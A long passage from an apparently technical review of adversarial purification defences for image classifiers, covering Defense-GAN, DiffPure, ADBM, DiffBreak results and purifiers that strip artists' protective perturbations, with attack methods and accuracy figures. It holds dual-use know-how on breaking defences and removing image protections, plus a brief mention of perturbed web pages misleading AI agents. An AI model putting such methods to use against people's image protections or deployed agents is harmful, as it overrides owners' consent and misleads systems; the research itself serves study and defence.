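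They did vary the strength of PGD and MI-FGSM, using budgets of 2/255, 5/255 and 10/255 and between 10 and 100 steps. Accuracy hardly changed with the number of steps, which they interpret as stability. But an attack that ignores the translator can't use extra steps to find its weaknesses, which end-to-end PGD was able to do with CAP-GAN.

There is little reason to expect the Kyushu translator to survive such an attack, since HGD is also a U-Net trained on pairs and its accuracy fell to 0%. The comparison with rival defences is not reassuring either. One of them, which averaged 37% in the 2024 tests, combines wavelet denoising with Pixel Deflection, which randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones. Athalye and Carlini had already used BPDA to reduce Pixel Deflection's accuracy to 0% at ε = 4/255.

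Keeping the translator's weights secret would probably not help much. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* describes an attack on MagNet, a defence that detects and repairs adversarial images with autoencoders. The attackers didn't have the defender's autoencoders, so they trained their own and made adversarial images that fooled those. The same images fooled the defender's system 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10, with perturbations about 40% to 50% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier. An attacker could copy the Kyushu translator in the same way, using public ImageNet photographs, the published training method and a consumer graphics card.

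## DiffPure and ADBM: purification with diffusion models

A translator like the Kyushu group's may depend on which attacks it was trained on. Projection methods avoid this problem by learning only from clean images. Since 2022, much of the work on projection methods has used diffusion models, although one diffusion-based purifier, ADBM, does train on attacked images.

### Defense-GAN and the pictures its generator can draw

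Defense-GAN has no encoder, so it searches for the code z whose generated picture G(z) is closest to the input. Samangouei and colleagues ran 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting codes. They tested the method against FGSM attacks with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Defense-GAN raised one classifier's accuracy under attack from 21.7% to 98.8% on MNIST and from 10.2% to 87.9% on Fashion-MNIST.

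Samangouei and colleagues credited the search loop for this, because an attacker has to compute gradients through all 200 steps. But their own results suggest that these gradients were bad. When they transferred FGSM images from a substitute network, the same Fashion-MNIST classifier kept at most 58.6% accuracy, so an attacker with less knowledge of the system lowered accuracy more. Athalye and colleagues noticed another warning sign in the same paper, where a Carlini–Wagner attack with no limit on perturbation size fooled even the most vulnerable classifier on only 30% of images.

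Athalye and colleagues then asked whether a perfect search would make the defence secure. They skipped the search and looked directly for a code whose picture was close to x but got the wrong label, by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong and c is a weight. The gradient passes through the generator only once, and the attack succeeded on every image. The average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier. A perfect search would return such a picture unchanged, since G can draw it exactly. So a generator trained only on clean images can still produce adversarial ones.

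The real search is imperfect, and it shifted these pictures enough to make the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA instead, which reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* (2022) reports a larger drop on Fashion-MNIST, where Defense-GAN's accuracy was 85.20% under ordinary PGD and 26.61% under BPDA.

The same paper proposes a version of latent-space search that doesn't hide its gradients. Its generator takes a class and a latent code, and the system picks the class whose generated images come closest to the input. This works fairly well on MNIST, with 85.77% accuracy under PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell from 84.48% on clean images to 36.92%, while an adversarially trained classifier kept 71.70%.

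### DiffPure: add noise, then remove it

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise. During training it receives pictures with Gaussian noise of many different strengths and learns to predict the noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned an existing model of this kind into a purifier called DiffPure. The model has never seen an attacked image. Purification takes three steps:

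1. Add noise to the input up to a chosen time t*, where 0 means no noise and 1 means almost nothing but noise.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise a little at a time. Each step also adds a small amount of fresh noise.
3. When the time is back at 0, pass the picture to the classifier.

The formula for the first step is

x(t*) = √α(t*) · (x + δ) + √(1 − α(t*)) · n,

where n is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues mostly used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, this multiplies the picture by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps. That is five times the largest change an attacker can make at ε = 8/255.

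The choice of t* is a trade-off. If t* is zero, DiffPure returns the attacked image unchanged. If it is too large, the noise hides the image's content as well as the perturbation, and the model generates a new picture. Suppose the model in the two-pixel example returns whichever clean image is closer to the noised one. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the attacked image (0.7, −0.3) turns into (1, 0) 99% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, this falls to 76%, and even the clean image (1, 0) ends up in the wrong class 16% of the time.

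Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first says that noised clean images and noised attacked images become more alike as t* grows, as measured by KL divergence. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original:

‖T(x + δ) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + terms that grow with t*.

This shows why t* should not be too large. But the bound is never smaller than the perturbation itself, so it can't show that DiffPure removes any of the perturbation.

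In its original experiments, DiffPure looked more robust than adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it had 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.02% on clean images. The best adversarially trained classifier of the same size and without extra training data had 65.24% under attack. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, DiffPure had 40.93% with a ResNet-50, compared with 37.89% for adversarial training. Nie and colleagues computed these attacks through the purifier, which most earlier work on purifiers had not done.

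DiffPure also stayed fairly accurate when the attacker changed the kind of perturbation. One CIFAR-10 classifier, adversarially trained on changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, had 49.0% accuracy against such changes but only 4.8% against an attack that bends the image slightly. DiffPure had 70.0% accuracy against the first attack and 55.0% against the second.

Much of the measured robustness depended on random noise. When Nie and colleagues used a version of the denoising process that adds no fresh noise, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports attacks by an opponent who knows the random noise in advance, and concludes that diffusion purifiers mainly evade attacks through randomness and lack the ability to remove the perturbations. If so, an attacker who can't predict the noise has trouble finding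 an effective direction for the perturbation, but a perturbation in such a direction will often survive purification.

The method is also slow. *AMRM-Pure* reports that DiffPure takes 12.39 seconds for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images and 81.54 seconds for 32 ImageNet images. A GAN translator, by contrast, needs only one pass through one network.

### The same purifier under better gradients

The gradients of a long denoising process are hard to compute because ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs constant memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on that of a numerical solver.

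Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process, in which the attacker adds the same amount of noise but removes it in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The resulting gradients are for a slightly different purifier, but they made the attack much stronger. Under PGD, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. The accuracy of GDMP, a guided purifier that also steers the denoising towards the input picture, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with surrogate gradients.

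Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, then computed the full gradients of the purifier itself. They ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 samples of the noise. The following results are all for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, though the classifiers behind it differ slightly:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
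| AutoAttack, Lee and Kim's test | 63.60% |
| PGD, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |
| PGD, full gradients, 200 steps | 45.83% |

Doubling the number of steps or noise samples did not lower accuracy further. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that their test was reliable, although it shows only that more of the same attack doesn't help.

Even so, 45.83% is far better than any translator has shown in a comparable test. CAP-GAN's accuracy fell to 6.58% at the same perturbation budget after only 40 attack steps.

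### ADBM: a diffusion model that learns from attacks

Li and colleagues argue that DiffPure uses an unsuitable model, because an ordinary diffusion model has learned to start from noised clean images but a purifier gives it noised attacked images. DiffPure relies on the two being nearly the same. But the noise doesn't remove the perturbation, and at t* = 0.1 about 95% of δ remains beneath it. More noise would hide δ better but destroy more of the image's content.

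The adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) learns a path, or bridge, from attacked images with added noise to the clean originals, so it translates from the attacked domain to the clean one. Like the Kyushu translator, it trains on matched pairs.

To see what changes, take an ordinary diffusion model first. With T steps of noise, where α_t is the value of α after step t, the model n_θ receives √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · n and learns to predict n. ADBM adds a shrinking share of the perturbation to the input:

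x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · n + s_t · δ,

s_t = α_T (1 − α_t) / ((1 − α_T) √α_t).

At the noisiest step, t = T, x_t looks like an attacked image with noise added. At t = 0, the perturbation is gone and x_t is the clean image. With T = 100 and the usual noise schedule, the share s_t is 95% at step 100 and 26% at step 50.

The model then has to predict the noise and the perturbation together. Its loss is

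L = E‖n + c_t · δ − n_θ(x_t, t)‖², with c_t = s_t / √(1 − α_t).

Setting δ to zero gives the ordinary diffusion loss, so ADBM can start from an existing diffusion model and fine-tune it. Li and colleagues needed 30,000 training steps for this, about a tenth of the original training. They chose the formula for s_t so that δ drops out of the rule for each denoising step, because at test time the purifier receives only x + δ and can't separate x from δ.

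The perturbations come from attacking the purifier and classifier together, as in JATP, rather than from a fixed set of attacked images. For each training image, the system fixes a diffusion time and a noise sample, then runs three steps of PGD to find a perturbation δ that makes the classifier mislabel the denoised image. It then trains the purifier on that δ. This requires true labels and access to the classifier but doesn't change the classifier.

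Changing any one of these choices removed most of ADBM's gain over DiffPure. The complete ADBM reached 47.7% robust accuracy, compared with 42.2% for DiffPure in the same test. Robust accuracy fell to 44.0% when Li and colleagues ignored the classifier while making the perturbations, to 44.3% when they let the time vary during the attack, and to 43.7% when they let the noise vary.

Li and colleagues also prove that if ADBM's training loss reaches zero, a single denoising step removes the perturbation perfectly. DiffPure has no comparable guarantee. In practice, though, ADBM's loss won't reach zero, because the model would have to work out exactly how much of each pixel in a noisy picture is noise. The theorem also covers only perturbations like those in training, and an attacker can look for others.

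### How robust ADBM is

The main comparison used CIFAR-10 and three kinds of attack. One limits the change to each pixel, as in most of the tests described so far. The other two limit the sum of all the changes to 12, or their straight-line length to 1. Both ADBM and the adversarially trained classifier had trained only on the first kind. Li and colleagues attacked each defence with the method they considered strongest against it, which was AutoAttack for the classifier and 200 steps of averaged PGD for the purifiers. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

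| Defence | Clean | ε = 8/255 per pixel | Sum of changes | Straight-line length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

ADBM beats DiffPure in all three tests by a modest 2.5 to 5.5 points, though results on 512 images varied by about two points between runs. Training on attacks of the first kind also helped against the other two kinds, which is encouraging given how narrowly some of the GAN purifiers generalised.

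Against the usual attack, adversarial training is 23 percentage points more accurate than ADBM, helped by about 50 million extra training images generated by a diffusion model. But if the attacker can choose among the three kinds of perturbation, the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy is at most 8.48%, compared with at most 47.7% for ADBM. Which defence is better depends on whether the defender can predict the kind of perturbation an attacker will use.

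ADBM looks strongest against attackers who have no gradients. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, its accuracy was 93.16% under RayS and 93.32% under Square Attack, both with ε = 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifier scored 75.16% and 67.23%. These attacks query the model repeatedly, using up to 5,000 search steps per image. A purifier that gives a slightly different answer each time is hard to attack this way, because the attacker can't tell whether a change in the output came from their change to the image or from the noise. *AMRM-Pure* lists ADBM's accuracy on SVHN under end-to-end PGD as 47.90%, so ADBM has weaknesses that the query attacks didn't find.

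An ADBM model trained with one classifier worked about as well in front of two others, one of them a vision transformer, which has a very different design. ADBM also needs few denoising steps, and kept 45.7% with one step compared with 47.7% with five. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) also reduces the number of steps, using distillation to train a network to do in one step what a diffusion model does in many.

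### DiffBreak: ten chances instead of one

Most tests of diffusion purifiers run the purifier once on the final attacked image and check the label. Since the purifier is random, a second run could give a different label. Suppose each run on an attacked image has an independent 10% chance of leading to the wrong label. A single test then gives 90% accuracy, but if the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs to succeed only once, accuracy falls to 35%. If the defender instead purifies the image ten times and takes the majority label, accuracy rises to almost 100%.

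Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, measured both. They also checked the code behind earlier attacks and found errors in all the existing programs for computing full gradients. A rounding error made one widely used library call the denoiser at slightly wrong times, so it computed the gradient of a somewhat different calculation from the one that had produced the purified image. Other programs ignored the gradients of the guidance that some purifiers use.

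Correct gradients lowered accuracy even with only one purification per test. DiffPure fell from 62.11% in an earlier study to 48.05%, although Kassis and colleagues used only ten attack steps. The drop was much larger when they counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to a wrong label. The last two columns below are for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. The earlier results come from other papers, and the one for GDMP is for BPDA. In the first three rows, the number of purifications per image was eight on ImageNet and ten on CIFAR-10. In the last row it was 128:

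| Purifier | Earlier test | Any wrong label counts | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 71.29% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 44.39% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 75.59% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| MimicDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 92.67% | 2.73% | 25.78% |

The third column uses a harsh standard, but random errors alone don't explain the results, since DiffPure still scored 89.06% by that standard on clean CIFAR-10 images. Whether the standard is fair depends on the application. A login system can block a user after a few failed attempts, while someone trying to get past a spam filter can often send the same picture repeatedly. An adversarially trained classifier gives the same answer every time it sees an image, so both ways of counting give it the same score.

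Majority voting makes DiffPure more robust, at ten times the cost, but it doesn't bring back the original figure.

MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attacker can affect the output only through that guidance. Computing the gradient through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The original test therefore computed no meaningful gradient, and the high accuracy it reported reflected a faulty attack and did not show that the defence worked.

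Kassis and colleagues attribute these failures to the denoiser, which is itself a neural network with exploitable errors. It is meant to pull any input back towards realistic images, but an end-to-end attack can steer the denoising so that the model generates an image the classifier gets wrong. The original perturbation therefore doesn't have to survive purification. Athalye and colleagues had found the same weakness in Defense-GAN's generator.

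If that is right, attacks designed specifically for diffusion purifiers should be unnecessary. *DiffAttack* (2023) is one such attack, designed to handle vanishing gradients, memory limits and randomness. It adds a separate loss at each denoising step. With corrected gradients, it did no better than AutoAttack against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under majority voting. On ImageNet, with a vision transformer as the classifier, it left accuracy 9.4 points higher than AutoAttack did.

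A final attack defeated even majority voting. It makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, because fine-grained noise hides these less well than it hides isolated changes. Accuracy under majority voting fell to 3.13% or less on CIFAR-10 and to below 1% on ImageNet. These figures can't be compared with the others, because the attack keeps a measure of visible difference below a threshold instead of limiting the change to each pixel to ε. With an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 0.78%.

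### Purifiers in 2026

Stricter tests have become common. *NADD* (2026), for example, averages each gradient over 20 noise samples. Several newer purifiers adjust an image's pixels step by step to improve a score from a generative model, instead of adding noise once and removing it.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, use a diffusion model at several noise levels at once. When the model denoises a heavily noised copy, the result u_c is smooth and less affected by the attack, but it lacks detail. When it denoises a lightly noised copy, the result u_f keeps the detail and perhaps some of the perturbation. With two levels, TARO moves the image towards

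u_c + γ(u_f − u_c),

where γ sets how much detail to put back. This is the trade-off in DiffPure's t* again, but with both ends available at the same time. Wesego and Rooshenas report higher robust accuracy than earlier diffusion purifiers when the attacker has a budget per pixel, without any training on attacks. Perturbations limited by their straight-line length were harder to remove.

AMRM-Pure uses a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. The model weights each visible patch by its relevance to the hidden one. In one example, the hidden patch showed a hole in a tape, and the model relied mostly on a similar hole and the surrounding patches. After an attack too faint to see, it relied on distant patches with different colours and shapes, and the reconstruction got much worse. AMRM-Pure therefore changes the attacked image, within a limit, to reduce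 the reconstruction error. In effect, the defender uses the attacker's method, PGD, to make the image more consistent with itself.

The best version uses a diffusion model for the reconstruction and fine-tunes it with a classification loss. On CIFAR-10, it kept 62.13% accuracy under 200 steps of averaged PGD with ε = 8/255, and 93.11% on clean images. Without fine-tuning, it kept 50.57% under the same attack. The same paper lists robust accuracy of 42.20% for DiffPure, 47.70% for ADBM and 55.76% for a DiffPure model trained on adversarial perturbations by the method in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. Training with attacks or labels therefore seems to help diffusion purifiers, as it helped JATP.

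*AMRM-Pure* also claims to beat adversarial training. It bases this on AutoAttack, which it acknowledges is too weak against diffusion purifiers. The table compares the best adversarially trained classifier in the paper, which dates from 2023, with the purifier under both attacks. All the figures are for ε = 8/255 and the same type of classifier. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes:

| Dataset | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, averaged PGD |
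|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.35% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.65% | 40.13% | 29.91% |
| SVHN | 61.85% | 66.12% | 55.90% |

Under AutoAttack, the purifier is more accurate than adversarial training on all three datasets. When each defence is tested against the stronger attack reported for it, adversarial training is more accurate on all three, by 1.2 to 6 points. The second comparison is more useful because an attacker will choose whichever method works. The same caution applies to CausalDiff's 83.01%, which also came from AutoAttack. Adversarial training had the advantage of a million extra training images, while the purifier was slightly more accurate on clean images. A larger adversarially trained classifier in Li and colleagues' comparison kept 70.72% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

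The 62.13% figure may still be too high. *AMRM-Pure* takes its gradient method partly from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. When Kassis and colleagues repeated that paper's test of DiffPure with their own gradients, accuracy was 25 points lower, at 30.86%.

The purifier's design raises a second doubt. Each step moves every pixel up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of a gradient. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so if an attacker differentiates these steps exactly, each one looks like the identity and the attack becomes BPDA. A stronger attack might replace the sign with a smooth function. Wesego and Rooshenas found more generally that an attack can greatly overstate a purifier's robustness if it doesn't differentiate properly through the purifier's inner loop.

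It is also unclear whether a diffusion purifier is worth putting in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure raised such a classifier's accuracy, whereas APE-GAN and HGD had lowered it. But they used an AutoAttack test that later work showed was too weak. Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier was no more robust with PixelDefend than without it.

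Researchers have started to test purifiers for AI agents that read web pages as images. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) considers a content provider who perturbs pages in a web shop to mislead such an agent. On 60 pages, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise when the attacker didn't know about the defence. It fell to 8.3% and 12.1%, respectively, when the attacker did know.

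## VAE-Trans: removing perturbations that were added to protect images

Some people add perturbations to their own pictures to protect them. An artist may want to stop a generative model from imitating her style, and someone who posts a portrait may not want strangers to edit it. Researchers have built tools that slightly change such pictures before publication, so that models that later edit them or learn from them give poor results. Here the picture's owner uses the attacker's methods, and a purifier that removes the perturbations helps unauthorised users get around the protection.

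Many of these tools target systems such as Stable Diffusion, in which a diffusion model edits a picture's latent code between an encoder E and a decoder D. PhotoGuard, as Kim, Nam and colleagues explain in *BlurGuard* (2025), can attack the encoder by using PGD to minimise

‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖²,

where z_target is, for example, the code of a grey image. The protected photograph still looks like a face to a person, but the diffusion model receives a code closer to that of a grey rectangle. Other tools disrupt the diffusion model itself. The usual budget is 16/255, twice the usual budget for attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

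### A new encoder with the old decoder

*Purify Once, Edit Freely*, a March 2026 paper by a team based mainly at Peking University, introduces two purifiers for protected pictures, VAE-Trans and EditorClean. VAE-Trans retrains the encoder of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and leaves the decoder frozen. The training images are ordinary public pictures with added Gaussian noise η. The new encoder Ẽ minimises

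L = (1/d) · ‖Ẽ(x + η) − E(x)‖²,

where d is the length of the code. It learns to give a noisy picture the code that the old encoder gives the clean one. The purified picture is D(Ẽ(x + δ)).

In the two-pixel example, suppose the old encoder computes the code x1 + 5·x2 and the decoder turns a code z into (z, 0). An owner can protect (1, 0) by changing it to (1, −0.2), whose code is 0, so it decodes to a blank picture. A new encoder of the same form, trained on the two clean images with a little noise, learns a weight of almost 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, because x2 contributes only noise. It gives the protected image a code of about 1, which the decoder turns into roughly (1, 0).

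Like VAE-Trans, UNIT and the Lancaster system join one domain's encoder to another domain's decoder, but they train without matched pairs, so a wrong code can still produce a low loss. The Peking team made VAE-Trans's noisy training images from clean originals, so the correct code for each image is known, and the method doesn't need a discriminator or a translation to the other domain and back. But VAE-Trans trains on noisy images, not protected ones, so it works only if an encoder that ignores random noise also ignores protective perturbations.

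The team uses VAE-Trans to test whether protections survive a change of encoder. However, the new encoder has different weights and has also learned to suppress noise, so the test confounds the two effects. An independently trained encoder that had never learned to remove noise would help separate them.

EditorClean redraws the protected picture with FLUX.1 Fill, a large image model whose architecture differs from Stable Diffusion's. The team expected a perturbation computed for one architecture to have little effect on another. EditorClean adds fresh noise to the picture, as DiffPure does, and instructs the model to draw the same scene without noise. A little extra training on pairs of noisy and clean pictures adapts the model to this task.

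### How much protection is left

The team tested six protections, all computed against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255. The test set has 42 pictures, mostly celebrity portraits. Each comes with ten editing instructions and five masks that mark the area to change, which makes 2,100 edits. The figures below compare the edit of a purified picture with the same edit of the clean original. They are PSNR values in decibels, and higher values mean that the purifier undid more of the protection:

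| Protection | No purifier | JPEG | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 16.27 | 16.38 | 18.53 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 16.94 | 17.30 | 19.35 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 18.35 | 17.66 | 19.32 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 16.32 | 16.84 | 17.87 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 16.39 | 16.88 | 17.52 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 16.98 | 16.99 | 19.14 |
| None (clean picture) | – | 22.23 | 17.55 | 19.58 |

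The last row gives the score for an unprotected picture. VAE-Trans reaches only 17.55 there, because it changes even clean pictures. It scores about the same on AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard, so little of those two protections seems to remain. EditorClean scores within about one decibel of its score on an unprotected picture for four protections, and within about two for Mist and PhotoGuard.

The paper calls 19.58 the clean-image baseline, which is a little generous because it is the score of a clean picture after EditorClean has redrawn it. That score corresponds to a typical error of 27 brightness steps. But the error may not matter to an unauthorised user, since an edit can look good even if it differs from the one the original would have produced.

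Image owners can't easily respond with stronger perturbations, since the team considers the distortion at 16/255 the upper limit of realistic use. At 8/255, EditorClean scored between 19.38 and 19.68 on all six protections, about the same as on unprotected images. Plain JPEG compression did better than EditorClean on DiffusionGuard, scoring 20.31.

EditorClean also restored the ability to imitate an artist's style. The team trained a model on a few pictures by each of three artists and used a classifier to check the style of the pictures it generated. When Mist protected the training pictures at 8/255, 0.7% of the generated pictures had the right style. After EditorClean was applied, 99.3% did, compared with 99.7% for unprotected art. The team did not include VAE-Trans in this test.

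The explanation that protections transfer poorly between models has mixed support. Perturbations computed for Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked about as well on version 2.0 as on 1.5 when no purifier was used. Five other editing systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, edited protected pictures about as well as clean ones, but the paper supports this with example pictures rather than scores.

### Simple filters and ordinary image editors

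Purifying a protected picture may not even require a trained model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, studied protections against DreamBooth, a method that teaches an image generator a person's face from a few photographs. They purified protected photographs, trained DreamBooth on them, and asked it for portraits. The table gives the percentage of portraits in which a detector found no face, so higher values mean more protection:

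| Protection | No purifier | Simple filters | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| SimAC | 100 | 13 | 23 |
| DisDiff | 87 | 17 | 23 |
| HF-ADB | 13 | 10 | 17 |

The figure was 13% for unprotected photographs. The filters are standard smoothing operations without machine learning, yet they did about as well as DiffPure by this measure. HF-ADB puts its perturbation into the image's fine detail to make it hard to remove. The noise tended to persist after purification, but it gave hardly any protection even before purification.

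The table covers only one person and 30 portraits per condition. Chen and colleagues report the same trend for other people and give scores for a second person, whose images were protected by SimAC. How well the protections worked also depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked for a "photo" instead of a "dslr portrait", even the best protection hid the face in only 27% of pictures.

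In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need ...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general image-editing models as purifiers, with no extra training. They tested six protection schemes, some of which are watermarks that help an owner trace a picture. Before purification, UnGANable, which is meant to prevent face manipulation, stopped every attempt in their test set. After purification with Stable Diffusion 3, 77.8% of the attempts reproduced the right face, compared with 63% after Gaussian smoothing alone.

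Most protection tools are public, so anyone can run one on their own pictures to get matched pairs of protected and unprotected images for training. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes LightShed, a purifier trained on such pairs, which estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. In the UnGANable test, however, the choice of model mattered more than training on pairs. Such training raised an older model's success rate from 63.7% to 69.7%, still below that of Stable Diffusion 3 without it.

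### The order of moves

Many of the purifiers that succeed here would be poor defences for a classifier, because an attacker could search for a perturbation δ that gets past the purifier T after the defender deploys it. They can succeed here because the image's owner has to choose δ before publishing the picture, and a user can then search for a purifier that removes it.

Let S(T, δ) measure how well T removes δ. With the best play on both sides, the results are

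- classifier defence: max over T of min over δ of S(T, δ)
- image protection: min over δ of max over T of S(T, δ)

The second value can never be lower than the first. For example, suppose there are two perturbations and two purifiers, and each purifier removes only one perturbation, a different one in each case. An attacker who knows which purifier will be used can always win by picking the perturbation it doesn't remove. An owner who has to pick a perturbation first always loses, because the other side can then choose the purifier that removes it.

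Radiya-Dixit and Hong (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that photographs perturbed to mislead face recognition systems have to fool all future models, because people perturb them "once and for all". A company that has collected the pictures can wait for better technology. They therefore expect no arms race, since an improved perturbation tool can't help pictures that someone has already copied.

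Results from Pleimling and colleagues illustrate the value of waiting for a newer model. Stable Diffusion 1.5 left one watermark detectable in 88% of pictures, compared with 26% for the newer FLUX. A user can also try several purifiers and keep the best-looking result. Someone defending a classifier usually can't check results this way, because a wrong label isn't obvious.

Which test is fair also depends on whether the perturbation or the purifier came first. When the Peking team put EditorClean in front of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy rose from 0% to 65.6% on AutoAttack images made without taking the purifier into account. That test is too easy for a classifier defence, since an attacker could adapt to the purifier. An owner who published a picture before EditorClean existed could not have done so, which makes the same kind of test realistic for image protection.

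Owners can at least prepare for purifiers that already exist. Pleimling and colleagues tried this by running their own purifier after every step of computing UnGANable's perturbation. They tested 17 pictures whose protection the purifier had removed before, and the new protection survived on only 17% of them. The optimisation stalled after a few steps. They apparently didn't compute gradients through the purifier, which an end-to-end attacker would do, so a better method might protect more pictures.

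### Protections designed to survive

BlurGuard, the protection that Kim, Nam and colleagues propose, tries to prepare for purifiers in general. Photographs have most of their contrast in coarse patterns, whereas ordinary protective perturbations add a lot of fine detail. This can make a perturbation easy for a purifier to remove even if people can't see it. BlurGuard divides the picture into regions and blurs the perturbation by a different amount in each:

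x_protected = x + Σᵣ Mᵣ · blur(δ, σᵣ),

where Mᵣ selects region r and σᵣ sets the strength of the blur. An extra loss keeps the balance of coarse and fine patterns close to that of the original.

Kim and colleagues tested seven purifiers, including JPEG compression and DiffPure, and scored each picture using the purifier that removed the most protection from it. Their main measure, FID, measures how much the set of edited protected pictures differs from the set of edited originals, with higher values meaning more protection. BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its score after purification, while four competing methods kept between 38.5% and 48.4%.

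That comparison overstates BlurGuard's advantage, because its score was much lower before purification. It fell from 116.2 to 107.9, while AdvDM's fell from 255.6 to 98.3, so BlurGuard's lead after purification is about 10%. The blurring helped more when Kim and colleagues added it to Mist, whose score after purification rose from 91.0 to 137.9. BlurGuard isn't tuned to particular purifiers, so it may resist some that appear later. The seven purifiers in the test did not include VAE-Trans or EditorClean.

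VINE, a watermark that also relies on coarse patterns, resisted the image-editing models well and remained detectable in 87.8% of pictures after FLUX processed them. But Pleimling and colleagues noticed that the watermark was concentrated near the edges, and cropping less than 1% of each picture cut detection to 6.6%.

A protection can weaken as purifiers improve, as happened with MetaCloak, a 2024 protection against DreamBooth. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares two older purifiers with a new one, UDAP. UDAP runs a picture's code through the diffusion process and back, which reproduces clean pictures well and protected ones badly, then adjusts the code to reduce the error. Without purification, a face detector found no face in 73% of the pictures generated from photographs protected by MetaCloak. This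 fell to 54% after DiffPure and 48% after GridPure, a related purifier that works on patches, so much of the protection survived both. After UDAP it was 24%, compared with 9% for unprotected photographs.

The strongest recent counter-evidence is *I2V-DETACH* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which perturbs a picture so that a model asked to animate it draws less on the picture's content. On the video model CogVideoX, the similarity between the picture and the generated frames was 89.2 out of 100 without protection. A version of I2V-DETACH designed to resist purification lowered it to 63.3. Purifying the picture with GridPure raised the similarity only to 64.8, and the most effective of the four purifiers tested raised it to 70.5.

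Lee and colleagues did not test UDAP, VAE-Trans or EditorClean. The protection is also weaker when the user chooses a different video model from the one it was designed for. Perturbations that the basic version computed for CogVideoX lowered similarity by about 24 points on that model, but by only eight or nine on two others.
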